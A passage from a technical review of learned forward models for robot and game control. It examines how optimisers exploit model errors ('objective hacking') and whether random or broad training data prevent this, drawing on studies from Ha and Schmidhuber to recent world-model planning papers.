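
An inverse model trained through the third forward model would learn to leave the cart where it is. More recordings from the same controller could not tell the three apart. In general, if the demonstrator always takes the action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$ and $f$ is the true forward function, then

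$$\tilde f(s,a)=f(s,a)+h(s)\,\big(a-\pi(s)\big)$$

fits the recordings equally well for any function $h$, because the added term is zero whenever $a=\pi(s)$. The derivative with respect to the action changes by $h(s)$, however, and this derivative is what trains the inverse model. Jordan and Jacobs had noticed the same difficulty with their pole balancer. The second forward model in the table also has a counterpart in practice, since some learned models ignore the action they receive and predict what the demonstrator would have done.

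Real demonstrators vary their actions a little, which helps only slightly. For a linear effect, the number of recordings needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the variance of the action in a given state. If a skilled operator's actions vary a hundredth as much as a random controller's in standard deviation, measuring the action's effect with the same precision takes 10,000 times as many recordings.

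Recordings of skilled behaviour also contain few failures. Kapitonova and Ball met this problem when they moved from the point mass to the simulated walking ant. When the objective contained only the task reward, the forward model could predict success where the simulated ant tipped over, jammed or fell. They suspected that the recordings contained too few failures for the forward model to be accurate in those cases. They inferred this from the model's errors, and it led them to build the game, in which they could control the training data.

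### Cheating inside a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early account of the problem in *World Models*. They trained a controller entirely inside a forward model of a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, and it could also move so that a fireball vanished as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a controller usually fails because it visits states away from the training distribution, where the forward model is wrong.

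Their forward model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the program samples from that range. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

| Temperature | Average survival in the forward model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
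| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Moving at random gives a real score of 210, so the controllers with nearly perfect predicted scores were slightly worse than chance.

This case is hard to explain by narrow data and gradients alone. The controller cheated even though the recordings came from 10,000 games played at random and the optimiser was an evolution strategy, which tries out variations of the controller and uses no gradient of the forward model. The main fault at low temperature was that the sampler never left the most likely outcome, in which no monster fires, whatever the player did. With more random sampling, the same recordings produced a controller that survived 1,092 steps, well above the 750 that count as solving the task. The recordings therefore contained enough information, but low-temperature sampling discarded some of it.

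### Gradient descent against search

A direct measurement of how the gap opens up comes from Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They studied test-time planners with a forward model that works on images: a fixed vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the forward model predicts the next list. The planner tries to make the predicted final list match that of a goal image. For each plan they computed

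$$\Delta=\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ is the predicted squared distance to the goal and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}$ is the squared distance after executing the plan in the simulator. A large positive $\Delta$, the model-simulator gap, means that the plan is worse than predicted.

One experiment compared gradient descent with the cross-entropy method on 50 new cases in a point-mass maze. Gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance, but the simulated distance did not fall with it, and the gap grew as optimisation went on. The cross-entropy method samples many action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples again around them, and it left practically no gap. It also reached the goal more often, in 92% of cases compared with 68% for gradient descent. On a two-joint arm the success rates were 66% and 42%, but on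 a task of passing through a door in a wall they were nearly equal, at 82% and 80%.

Agrawal and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that gradient descent moves smoothly into states outside the training data, where the forward model's errors are large. The other is that training on next-state prediction does nothing to make the predicted score a smooth function of the actions, so the score can have many false minima where the optimiser gets stuck. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) also identifies sensitive gradients and local minima as the difficulties to overcome. Its planner treats the intermediate states as separate variables, so the gradient does not have to pass through one long chain of predictions.

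The torque example shows that a badly shaped score can cause failure without any hacking. If the forward model has learned the drop accurately, it predicts 0 for every torque above 1. An optimiser that starts at 1.5 then has no slope to follow back, so it stays there, and the predicted and real payoffs are both 0. A model-simulator gap requires false minima, where the predicted score is better than the real one.

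The evidence in the paper favours the second explanation. The forward model for this maze was trained on 2,000 random recordings, although Agrawal and colleagues describe forward models in general as trained on expert trajectories. Retraining it on the planner's own plans did not shrink the gap, but a form of training that smooths the predicted score did. This does not rule out lack of coverage. The forward model predicts lists of numbers, and during optimisation it may produce lists that no image of the maze would give. Recordings of random movement in the maze can't include those lists.

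### Search can be misled too

Errors in the forward model can still lead a search without gradients to worse plans, even though the gap under search was near zero. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, tested this by running four rounds of the cross-entropy method on simulated walking and running bodies. The first round normally keeps the 32 of 256 candidates that the forward model ranks highest. In that round only, they replaced these with the 32 that were best in the simulator, then continued the search with the same faulty forward model. The final plan was better in all 12 combinations of body and training run, so the forward model's ranking errors in the first round had made the search's final plans worse.

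Their forward models were weak. By the last round, the predicted order of two candidates for the walking body matched the real order 50.3% of the time, about the same as chance. Their search also returns the single best-scoring candidate, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' search returns the average of the best 30. Averaging may give some protection, since an isolated false minimum has little influence on the mean.

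Cai and colleagues distinguish ranking error, where the forward model scores a worse plan above a better one, from search error, where the optimiser misses a plan that the forward model scores higher than the one it found. Gradient steps can reduce only search error. To test whether they help, Cai and colleagues used 52 trained forward models of another type and added two gradient steps on the eight best candidates in each round. For the ten models where the steps had raised the predicted score most, the real score, which can reach 1,000 per episode, rose by 67.8 points on average. For the other 42, the average change was 0.2 points. A small amount of gradient optimisation from a good starting point therefore did no harm on average, although some individual scores fell.

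### A case where the gap stayed small

Spieler and Behnke found little sign of exploitation with a gradient-based planner. On the one task where they measured it, swinging up a two-link pendulum, the difference between predicted and actual returns was small. They think this is probably because the plan is short enough and the planner makes a new one at every step, which corrects errors before they build up. They caution that forward models for other tasks may be less accurate.

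Neither reason clearly distinguishes this case from the maze, because Agrawal and colleagues also used short plans and replanned often when they measured success. The two cases differ more in other ways.

| | Agrawal and colleagues, point-mass maze | Spieler and Behnke, pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Length of plan | 5 predictions (25 simulator steps) | 15 predictions (30 simulator steps) |
| Starting point | Random actions | Actions from a trained policy |
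| Gradient steps per plan | 100 | 1 |
| Training data | Fixed set of random recordings | Growing set that includes the planner's own behaviour |
| Gap | Grows during optimisation | Small |

A single gradient step from a good policy can't take the plan far from familiar actions. Spieler and Behnke similarly suggest that, on the harder task of a running dog, staying close to the policy reduces the chance of off-support predictions. One version of their planner used three predictions and one gradient step by default. More steps or longer plans sometimes lowered its score, which they say may be due to an inaccurate forward model. The small gap on the pendulum is therefore probably due as much to light optimisation as to the short horizon.

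An inverse model gets neither form of protection during training. It starts from random weights, takes many gradient steps and, in the maze, plans 128 actions at once. Replanning can correct its course when the machine runs, but by then training has already stored any exploit in the weights. The network uses the same weights for every starting state, so an error it can exploit from only one state has little influence on them. The errors it learns to exploit are more likely to be systematic, such as a forward model's failure to ever predict a fall.

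## What coverage means and how much of it random behaviour provides

The case for random training data rests on four premises:

1. Objective hacking requires errors in the forward model.
2. The errors lie where the training data are thin.
3. Random behaviour fills the thin places.
4. The optimiser then stays where the forward model is right.

Kapitonova and Ball conclude that inverse models need "safely diverse dynamics coverage" rather than a competent demonstrator. They do not set out the argument this way, but their conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. In their game, the simulated ant has to collect pellets in the maze and avoid ghosts. The inverse model hacked its objective when the forward model had learned from competent play, but not when it had learned from random recordings, in which each move is to a neighbouring cell chosen uniformly at random.

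That hacking requires errors is true by definition. The other premises hold only under conditions.

### Errors where data are plentiful

Thin data and large errors often occur together, but each can occur without the other. The forward model of the point mass predicted strong forces well although its recordings contained mostly moderate ones. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes the opposite case, in which errors persist despite plentiful data. It splits a forward model's error into two parts. One part comes from having too few recordings and typically shrinks with the square root of their number. The other part remains however many recordings there are, because no model of the chosen type matches the real system.

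Broad data can even make a model of the wrong type worse where it used to be right. In the torque example, the straight line fitted to the careful operator's recordings correctly predicted a payoff of 0.5 at a torque of 0.5. The line fitted to the full range predicts −0.09 there, because a straight line cannot follow both the rise and the falls. So errors are reliably linked to thin data only if the model is flexible enough to fit everything the broad data contain.

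### States, pairs and sequences

"Coverage" can refer to several things, and they differ enormously in size. Take a maze of 100 cells with four possible moves in each.

| What the recordings should contain | Number in this maze |
|---|---|
| Every state (cell) | 100 |
| Every state-action pair (each move from each cell) | 400 |
| Every sequence of ten moves from each cell | About 105 million |

In a grid with four possible moves per cell, a patrol that visits every cell but always leaves a given cell in the same direction covers all the states but only a quarter of the state-action pairs. Recordings of a competent demonstrator also leave out many of the actions available in each state.

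More data does not necessarily increase coverage. A controller that always follows the same route through 20 cells covers 20 of the 400 pairs, however many trips it makes. If an engineer could put the robot in a random cell and order a random move on each trial, covering all 400 pairs would take about 2,600 trials on average.

Those trials require the ability to set the system to any state, which Ross and Bagnell call access to a generative model. Simulators often allow this, but a real robot has to reach a state before anyone can record what happens there. Random behaviour is therefore not the same as uniform data, because it samples actions evenly in each state it reaches, but the dynamics determine which states it reaches.

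### The concentrability coefficient

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, has a standard measure of how well data cover a policy. The concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of that pair in the recordings. If a policy spends 10% of its steps pushing through a doorway and only 0.1% of the recordings show that push, the coefficient is at least 100. As *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) explains, a large coefficient makes it difficult to learn about the policy from the data.

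*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes the coefficient of one policy from the uniform coefficient, which is the largest coefficient of any policy. To see how much the two can differ in the 100-cell maze, suppose an expert divides its time equally among the 20 pairs on its route, while the policy that the data covers worst spends nearly all its time on one poorly covered pair, such as pushing against a wall.

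| Recordings | Coefficient of the expert's policy | Coefficient of the worst policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 1 | Infinite |
| Uniform over all 400 pairs | 20 | About 400 |
| Half expert, half uniform | 1.9 | About 800 |

Expert data are ideal for learning the expert's route but don't help a model judge departures from it. An even mixture of expert and random data provides at least half the coverage of either source alone, so it is a sensible choice when it is unclear where the optimiser will go.

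For some algorithms, covering one good policy is enough. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that a finite coefficient for the best policy is necessary and sufficient for offline learning. The number of recordings that suffices is proportional to the coefficient, so on this measure the uniform data in the table would need about ten times as many as the mixture. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour in the data.

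The coefficient is less useful for checking a dataset in advance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute it exactly from the data, because its definition involves the unknown best policy. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that a coefficient of 1 is always possible in principle, because one could record the best policy itself. That requires already having the best policy, so it doesn't help when the policy still has to be learned.

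### Where the optimiser goes

The guarantees for one covered policy come from algorithms that mark down actions with little data behind them. An inverse model trained on the predicted score alone has no such caution, so covering a good policy does not protect it. Ross and Bagnell's analysis fits its case better. They fit a forward model to a fixed set of recordings, optimise a policy $\hat\pi$ against it, and compare the result with any other policy $\pi'$. With $J$ as the total real cost, where lower is better, they prove

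$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{C^{\hat\pi}+C^{\pi'}}{2}\,K\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far the optimiser fell short of $\pi'$ under the forward model, $\epsilon$ is the forward model's average error on its training distribution, and $K$ is a factor that grows with the square of the effective horizon. The coefficient $C^{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that operates where the data are thin. Ross and Bagnell regard $C^{\hat\pi}$ as the major drawback of training on a fixed batch. It depends on the policy the optimiser finds, which nobody knows beforehand, so the only safe course is to allow for the worst one. They think the worst case is likely in practice, because the optimiser tends to favour rarely explored regions where costs are underestimated.

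The optimiser therefore does not always stay where the forward model is accurate, and broad data help only if the model is accurate wherever the optimiser goes. Ross and Bagnell conclude that the best training distribution for this method is often the uniform one, when it is available.

Uniform data turn an infinite bound into a finite one, but the finite one is weak. In the 400-pair maze, an average error of 0.001 is compatible with an error of 0.4 on a single pair and none on the others, and the optimiser may head for that pair. With an effective horizon of 10 steps and costs between 0 and 1 per step, $K$ is 90. The bound on the loss against the expert's route, assuming perfect optimisation, is then

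$$\frac{400+20}{2}\times 90\times 0.001=18.9,$$

although the total cost can't exceed 10. A guaranteed loss of at most 1 would require an average error of about 0.00005. Ross and Bagnell can construct cases that meet their bound exactly, so a sharper analysis would not remove the problem in general, though most real cases are presumably much milder.

If the recordings instead come from running a base policy, they warn that $C^{\hat\pi}$ can be arbitrarily large and the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than the base policy. This warning also applies to moving at random from a fixed starting point, since that is a base policy too.

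### How far a random walk gets

A random walk spreads slowly because many of its steps cancel. In free space, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, a standard result given in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026). With steps of one cell, a walk takes about 100 steps to reach a typical distance of 10 cells, and about a million to reach 1,000.

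Speed behaves similarly. Suppose a point mass keeps 90% of its speed at each step and adds the force the controller applies, which is between −1 and 1. Sustained full force in one direction brings it to a speed of 10. Under forces drawn uniformly at random, its speed has a standard deviation of only 1.3, so a speed near 10 practically never occurs. The recordings therefore include full force and every position, but almost none of the high speeds that a time-optimal plan would use. An engineer could correct this by holding each random force for many steps. The recordings for the U-shaped maze did not have this problem because their controller steered towards random waypoints, which produced long, purposeful movements.

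Slow spreading is tolerable, but random behaviour fails seriously when a single wrong choice undoes earlier progress. For example, a corridor might have 30 junctions with two doors at each, one leading to the next junction and the other back to the start. A random walker gets through on one try in $2^{30}$, or about once in a billion, and makes about 2.1 billion choices on average before getting through for the first time. If the wrong door leads back by only one junction, the average is 930 choices.

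So covering the same number of states and actions with random behaviour can be easy or practically impossible, depending on how the states connect. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) studies the conditions that make it easy. It uses the covering length, which is the number of steps a behaviour needs to have a probability of at least one half of visiting every state-action pair at least once. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) relates this length to the pair that the behaviour visits least often. If the behaviour reaches some pair only once in a billion episodes, the covering length can't be short, however well the recordings cover everything else.

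A cleverer choice of fixed behaviour doesn't rescue the general case. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that even the best behaviour chosen in advance needs on the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, in the worst environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Two actions, 31 states and 30 steps again give a factor of $2^{30}$. Collecting data actively, with each choice informed by the results so far, needs exponentially fewer episodes.

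The corridor also reverses the usual ranking of random and expert data. One expert trip records all 30 correct doors. A million random tries typically get no further than about the 20th junction, so a forward model trained on them has to extrapolate over the last ten, and an optimiser planning 30 choices can exploit whatever the model predicts there. Random recordings cover more than expert recordings near the start but less at the far end. The maze in Kapitonova and Ball's game is more favourable to random data, because a wrong turn in an open corridor usually only means walking back.

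### Composing local transitions

If coverage is measured by counting whole action sequences, random data seems to cover far too little in almost any environment. The simulated ant in Kapitonova and Ball's mazes has eight joint torques, and its inverse model plans 16 steps at a time. If each torque had only three levels, there would be $3^{8\times16}$, or about $10^{61}$, different plans. Each ant dataset has about a million transitions, so it contains at most about a million 16-step sequences.

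A forward model does not need whole sequences in its training data. If it predicts one step accurately from every state, it can predict the outcome of any plan by feeding each predicted state into the next step. A person who knows where every street in a town leads can work out a route that nobody has walked. The game offers indirect evidence for this. Its plans have 32 moves in four directions, which makes about $10^{19}$ sequences before walls rule some out. No set of recordings could hold more than a tiny fraction of them, yet the inverse model trained with random data played above chance. Its forward model must have generalised from pieces of games to plans that were not in the recordings.

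Kong and colleagues rely on composition more openly. The main training data for their mazes are four million random moves on a grid. Each move goes to one of eight neighbouring points or stays in place. A local model learns what one action does, and a separate model learns from the same kind of random movement which places tend to lead to which. The planner picks the action whose predicted result makes the goal more likely. It then observes its actual position and chooses again, a safeguard that an inverse model lacks during training.

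Composition also requires the state to contain everything that affects the future. Suppose a motor overheats after 16 consecutive steps at full force in one direction, and the recorded state does not include its temperature. If a random controller picks among three force levels, a given stretch of 16 steps has a 1 in 43 million chance of matching this pattern. A million random transitions will most likely include no overheating, and a forward model trained on every position, speed and force will still predict that the motor keeps running. But optimising for speed tends to produce such long runs of full force. Adding temperature to the state would let the model learn how each step heats the motor, but the recordings would still need examples of a hot motor.

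Like their point mass model, Kapitonova and Ball's forward model for the ant predicts 16 steps at a time. It may learn to treat the 16 actions as a chain of similar steps, but its form doesn't require this, so unfamiliar combinations of actions within each chunk can still matter.

Even where composition works, there may be too many local transitions to record. The ant's state consists of 29 numbers. Dividing each into "low" and "high", and each torque into three levels, gives about 3.5 trillion state-action pairs, or 3.5 million for every recorded transition. That is far fewer than $10^{61}$, but the forward model still has to generalise between states as well as between sequences. How much data this takes depends on the regularities it can use. If the eight torques had separate, proportional effects at a given posture, nine well-chosen noiseless recordings would be enough to determine all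 of them. But if a foot's contact with the ground changes the effect abruptly, the model needs examples both with and without contact.

### Motor babbling and goal babbling

Roboticists ran into the limits of random data long before the current work on inverse models. In motor babbling, a robot picks joint angles at random from their full range and observes where its hand ends up. Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2010), in *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics*, give two reasons why this fails for bodies with many joints: incompatible solutions get averaged, and there are too many possible postures. The distal teacher avoids the averaging but not the second problem, because its forward model first needs an exhaustive exploration of the joint angles, which Rolf and colleagues call very inefficient for many joints.

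Choosing joint angles at random mostly produces crumpled postures when an arm has many links. In a planar arm one metre long, with equal links and joints that turn a full circle, random joint angles make the directions of the links independent. The hand's position is then the end of a random walk whose steps are the links. With two links, the hand is typically about 71 cm from the shoulder. With 50 links, it is typically 14 cm away, and it gets beyond 50 cm in only a few postures per million.

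In goal babbling, the robot explores by trying to reach targets. It starts near a comfortable home posture with a poor inverse model, which it uses to attempt straight hand movements between targets. Small random disturbances to the joint angles let it discover better movements. The robot gives each resulting example a high weight if the hand moved in the intended direction and moved far relative to the joints. It then refits the inverse model to the weighted examples and tries again. Because the disturbances are small and the weights filter out conflicting postures, the model no longer averages solutions that are far apart.

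Rolf and colleagues tested this on simulated one-metre arms with up to 50 joints. When the task was to control only the height of the hand, every trial succeeded for every number of joints, and the 50-joint arm was accurate to 2 cm after 10,000 rounds of learning. Controlling two coordinates also worked but took more rounds. Moving the right hand of a simulated Honda humanoid to targets in a 20 cm cube worked too.

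*Goal Babbling* (Rolf and Steil) reports that the number of movements needed to bring the error down to 10% increases only marginally as the number of joints rises from 2 to 50. *Online Goal Babbling for rapid bootstrapping of inverse models in high dimensions* (Rolf, Steil and Gienger, 2011) puts the requirement at a few hundred movements. *Efficient Exploratory Learning of Inverse Kinematics on a Bionic Elephant Trunk* (Rolf and Steil, 2014) reports that the method also worked on a physical elephant-trunk robot whose actuator limits were unknown and whose behaviour changed over time.

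This is strong evidence that broad random data is an inefficient way to learn reaching, but it does not show that goal babbling prevents objective hacking. The robot saves effort by learning one way to reach each target and leaving the alternatives unexplored. That is safe here because the inverse model learns from outcomes that really happened, and no optimiser searches a forward model for something better. If an engineer fitted a forward model to the same recordings and trained a new inverse model through it, the unexplored alternatives would be gaps in the forward model's training data that the new inverse model could exploit.

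Random exploration can be useful once a robot has found the right region. *Local Online Motor Babbling* (2019) used goal babbling to teach reaching to a robot arm with 10 joints and 24 air-driven muscles, then used an evolution strategy to search near the solutions for other muscle pressures that reached the same place. Even at the home position, which goal babbling had already explored well, the search widened the spread of pressures by up to a quarter of a muscle's working range. Such local random data show what the alternatives to a good action do, and require only a small fraction of the data needed to cover everything.

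### Random behaviour on real machines

In a simulator, a random controller can fall over a million times at no cost beyond the computing. For real machines, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes even ordinary data collection by a learning system as expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving and healthcare. Random actions make this worse, since nothing steers the machine away from damage. Nobody would collect random steering commands on a public road or random doses in a hospital, so the recordings there will have gaps where mistakes do the most harm.

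Random behaviour can also produce a lot of uninformative data. Suppose a walking robot under random torques stays upright for 10 seconds on average and then lies on the floor for a minute until someone picks it up. It is on its feet for only a seventh of the recorded time. A forward model needs some examples of falls, but it learns little from hours of the robot lying on the floor. Similarly, a robot arm that moves at random seldom touches the object it is meant to manipulate. Kong and colleagues used random exploration for navigation, but for moving a cube they used either expert recordings or a mixture of expert recordings and deliberately disturbed ones.

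Engineers can reduce both problems by randomising at a higher level. In Kapitonova and Ball's game, the random choice was which neighbouring cell to enter, and a separately trained walking controller set the joint torques. That controller's training included a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. A random sequence of cells explores a maze thoroughly, whereas a random sequence of torques might never get the ant out of the first cell. The game therefore tested random data on a small set of meaningful moves, with the hardest part of the control problem already solved by the walking controller.

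## Tests of broader data in other learned planners

Kapitonova and Ball found that random recordings removed objective hacking in one simulated game. Other researchers have varied the training data of other systems, and broader data usually improved the results. But few of these studies measured hacking directly, which requires both the predicted and the real score of the same plans. Most only counted how often a planner succeeded, and a planner can fail because it hasn't learned enough, without exploiting any error.

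### Exploratory data without a forward model

An early test used no forward model. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let a program explore with a simulated body for a million steps without a task. They then chose a task, computed its reward for every recorded step, and trained a policy on the labeled data. They used this procedure, which they called ExORL, to compare nine ways of exploring, from uniformly random actions to programs that seek out states they predict badly.

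The most relevant result concerns TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its policy by following the gradient of a learned estimate of future reward. Like an inverse model, it can settle on actions for which that estimate is too high. Algorithms that learn from fixed recordings usually include a safeguard, such as a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. On exploratory recordings, TD3 generally outperformed three algorithms with safeguards, even though it has none. On recordings from an agent that had been learning a single task, a version of TD3 with such a penalty performed best.

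Yarats and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of recordings, keeping the total at a million steps. On new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory recordings as with 100%. On the original task, TD3 without the penalty needed only a fairly small share of exploratory recordings to match the penalised version trained on purely task-specific ones.

Uniformly random actions beat all eight of the more elaborate methods on a robot arm, where those methods had pushed the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. On a two-legged walker, however, random actions did much worse than the representative exploration methods, perhaps because random torques seldom produce anything like a stride.

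Yarats and colleagues suspect that diverse recordings helped in ExORL because TD3 had to extrapolate less. However, ExORL measured only real reward and did not compare it with the learned estimates.

### Twins trained on the same recordings

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied a system much closer to an inverse model. They used DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on a forward model's predictions, and tested it on 31 simulated tasks in locomotion, manipulation and simple games. On each task they compared three agents:

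- The Active agent collects its own recordings as it learns, for a million steps.
- The Passive agent collects nothing and trains on all of the Active agent's recordings from the start.
- The Tandem agent receives the Active agent's training batches in the same order, and differs only in its random starting weights.

The Passive and Tandem agents often did worse, although they learned from the same recordings. In a maze with a point mass, only the Active agent reached the goal. The places along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the recordings, compared with 54.5 for the Passive agent's path and 37 for the Tandem agent's.

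Chen and colleagues attribute this to self-correction. If the forward model overrates some region, the Active agent's policy goes there, and the recordings of what happens correct the model. The other two agents can be drawn to different overrated regions, which the Active agent had no reason to visit, so its recordings cover those regions poorly.

To separate the effect of the forward model from that of the policy, Chen and colleagues also gave the Tandem agent an exact copy of the Active agent's forward model at every training step. The Tandem agent then did almost as well as the Active agent on a one-legged hopping task, but a large gap remained on a four-legged task. They conclude that differences in both the forward model and the policy contribute to the gap, in proportions that depend on the task.

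Chen and colleagues treated the second half of the Active agent's recordings, when it was already more skilled, as expert data. A Passive agent trained only on this data had a much larger prediction error on its own test runs than the other agents did, and it scored worse. The second half also contains only half as many steps as the full set, so comparing the two changes the volume of data as well as its breadth.

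They then collected exploratory recordings by rewarding the Active agent for reaching states on which several forward models disagreed. Passive agents trained on these recordings generally outscored the agent that collected them, and on some tasks matched an Active agent trained directly on the task. But on two hard tasks, running on four legs and picking up and placing an object, agents trained on purely exploratory recordings did far worse than those trained on task-oriented ones. Many of the exploratory recordings had nothing to do with the task. For four-legged running, rewarding exploration and the task equally produced better recordings than rewarding the task alone.

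Training the Passive agent partly on its own runs also helped. When these made up 10% of the data, its scores recovered to the Active agent's level. Another version collected new runs only when the prediction error on its test runs exceeded 1.35 times the error on the recordings. It needed new runs to make up 5.67% of the data on average.

This study comes closest to measuring hacking. Chen and colleagues recorded the forward model's error on the states each policy visited and compared predicted runs with real ones. But the size of the error shows only how wrong the forward model was about those states, not whether the error favoured visiting them. They also found that an agent can do well despite a large error, for example when the task doesn't require exact predictions. Exploitation is a plausible explanation of their results, but they did not isolate it.

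### Breadth against volume

Doubling a set of recordings usually adds both new situations and more examples of old ones. Kong and colleagues varied the two separately in tests of their maze planner. In one series of tests, they shortened the random walk that supplied the recordings but let it roam the whole maze. In another, they kept the walk at four million steps but confined it to part of the maze.

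| Steps in the random walk | Share of maze explored | Success, large maze | Success, giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | All | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 400,000 | All | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | All | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 4 million | All | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 4 million | Three quarters | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 4 million | Half | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 4 million | A quarter | 0.09 | 0.00 |

These figures are for the version of the planner that evaluates each action at the time scale that shows the most progress. For a version that averages over time scales, the figure on the large maze rose from 0.27 to 0.75 as the explored share grew from a quarter to the whole.

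In the large maze, the shortest walk passed through each cell about 136 times. Four million steps in a quarter of the maze gave about 22,000 visits per cell, but the planner succeeded only a fifth as often, so the extra data did not make up for the areas it missed. The amount of data also mattered. In the giant maze, the shortest walk visited every cell, about 73 times on average, but the planner still needed far more steps of training data to succeed.

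The effect of the explored share may have little to do with hacking. If starts and goals were spread evenly over a maze, the probability that both lay in the explored part would be 0.06 for a quarter of the maze, 0.25 for half and 0.56 for three quarters. The success rates in the large maze were 0.09, 0.24 and 0.56. The close match is partly luck, because the test used five fixed tasks, and the giant maze results do not match. Still, the large maze results are roughly what one would expect from a planner that works where it has data and has no useful guidance elsewhere. Kong and colleagues measured only task success, so their results cannot show whether the planner failed because it lacked guidance or because it was hacking its objective.

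#### When more of the same data is enough

Collecting more data from the same source can sometimes make the data broader. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained image-predicting forward models on recordings of expert controllers. One environment was a small grid world of four rooms, where they could check the prediction for every action in every state. When trained on 150 expert trajectories, the forward model predicted the result of the expert's usual move almost regardless of the action it was given. When trained on 300,000 trajectories from the same source, its predictions responded to the action almost perfectly.

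More trajectories can reveal the effects of unusual moves here because the experts in Bateman and colleagues' study chose actions with some randomness. The cart's controller never deviated from its rule, so no number of recordings could reveal what a push does. Suppose an expert passes through a given state in one trajectory out of ten, and makes an unusual move there once in a thousand visits. Then 150 trajectories will almost certainly contain no unusual move in that state, while 300,000 will contain about 30.

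Bateman and colleagues put a number on how much recordings reveal about actions. They measure how much a forward model's prediction error falls when it receives the action, compared with averaging over the actions that a given behaviour would take. Call this reduction $\hat I$. They prove that

$$\hat I \;\le\; I(A;S'\mid S).$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, given the current state $S$. It measures how much knowing the action actually reduces uncertainty about the next state under that behaviour. In a grid where three actions always lead to three different places, uniformly random behaviour gives 1.58 bits. An expert that takes its preferred action 99% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time gives 0.09 bits, and an expert that always takes its preferred action gives zero.

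The inequality applies to a forward model tested on the same behaviour that sets the bound. It doesn't cover the model's performance on actions outside its recordings, which depends on how the model extrapolates. In the four rooms, however, $\hat I$ correlated closely with prediction accuracy over all states and actions (r = 0.979).

Random recordings were the most informative in the four rooms, but only when each run started in a random state. They were much worse when runs started from a fixed state. Bateman and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage came from the variety of starting states rather than the randomness of the actions.

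#### Five hundred well-chosen episodes

Their harder environment was Push-T, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. There they tested Action Influence Maximization (AIM), a method of choosing what to record. AIM rewards the data-collecting controller for taking actions whose effects are easy to tell apart and for reaching rarely recorded states. It also keeps the controller fairly close to the expert's behaviour, so that new recordings extend the old ones gradually.

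After 500 AIM episodes, a forward model that had started with 3,000 expert episodes predicted the position of the robot's tip as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. A second test covered 33 steps and scored the predicted image by the tip or the block, whichever the model had rendered less accurately. Bateman and colleagues ran this test on the behaviour of a weak policy that imitates the expert and of a policy that pushes the block away from its usual goal.

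| Training episodes | Score on the imitator's runs | Score on push-away runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.203 | 0.147 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 driven by curiosity | 0.186 | 0.158 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.344 | 0.165 |
| 3,000 alternating between random movement and expert control | 0.266 | 0.226 |

The last row is strong evidence that broad data help. Training on these 3,000 mixed episodes gave a higher score than training on a hundred times as many expert episodes, although on the push-away runs the difference is within the margin of error. The curiosity-driven episodes show that unusual data do not always help. Bateman and colleagues suggest that such episodes can form clusters too far from the other recordings for the forward model to connect them. AIM also has limits, since on the push-away runs the large expert set did better than the small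 one with AIM episodes added.

Bateman and colleagues trained only one forward model per dataset, so they could not tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. All these results concern prediction accuracy. The team did not optimise a planner against the forward models, so hacking could not occur.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

A forward model trained without a task should in principle serve many tasks. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) formalizes a setting in which a planner has recordings of states and actions but no rewards, and must use them for various tasks in an environment whose layout may differ from the one recorded. It proposes PLDM, which learns a forward model on compressed representations of the state and plans with it.

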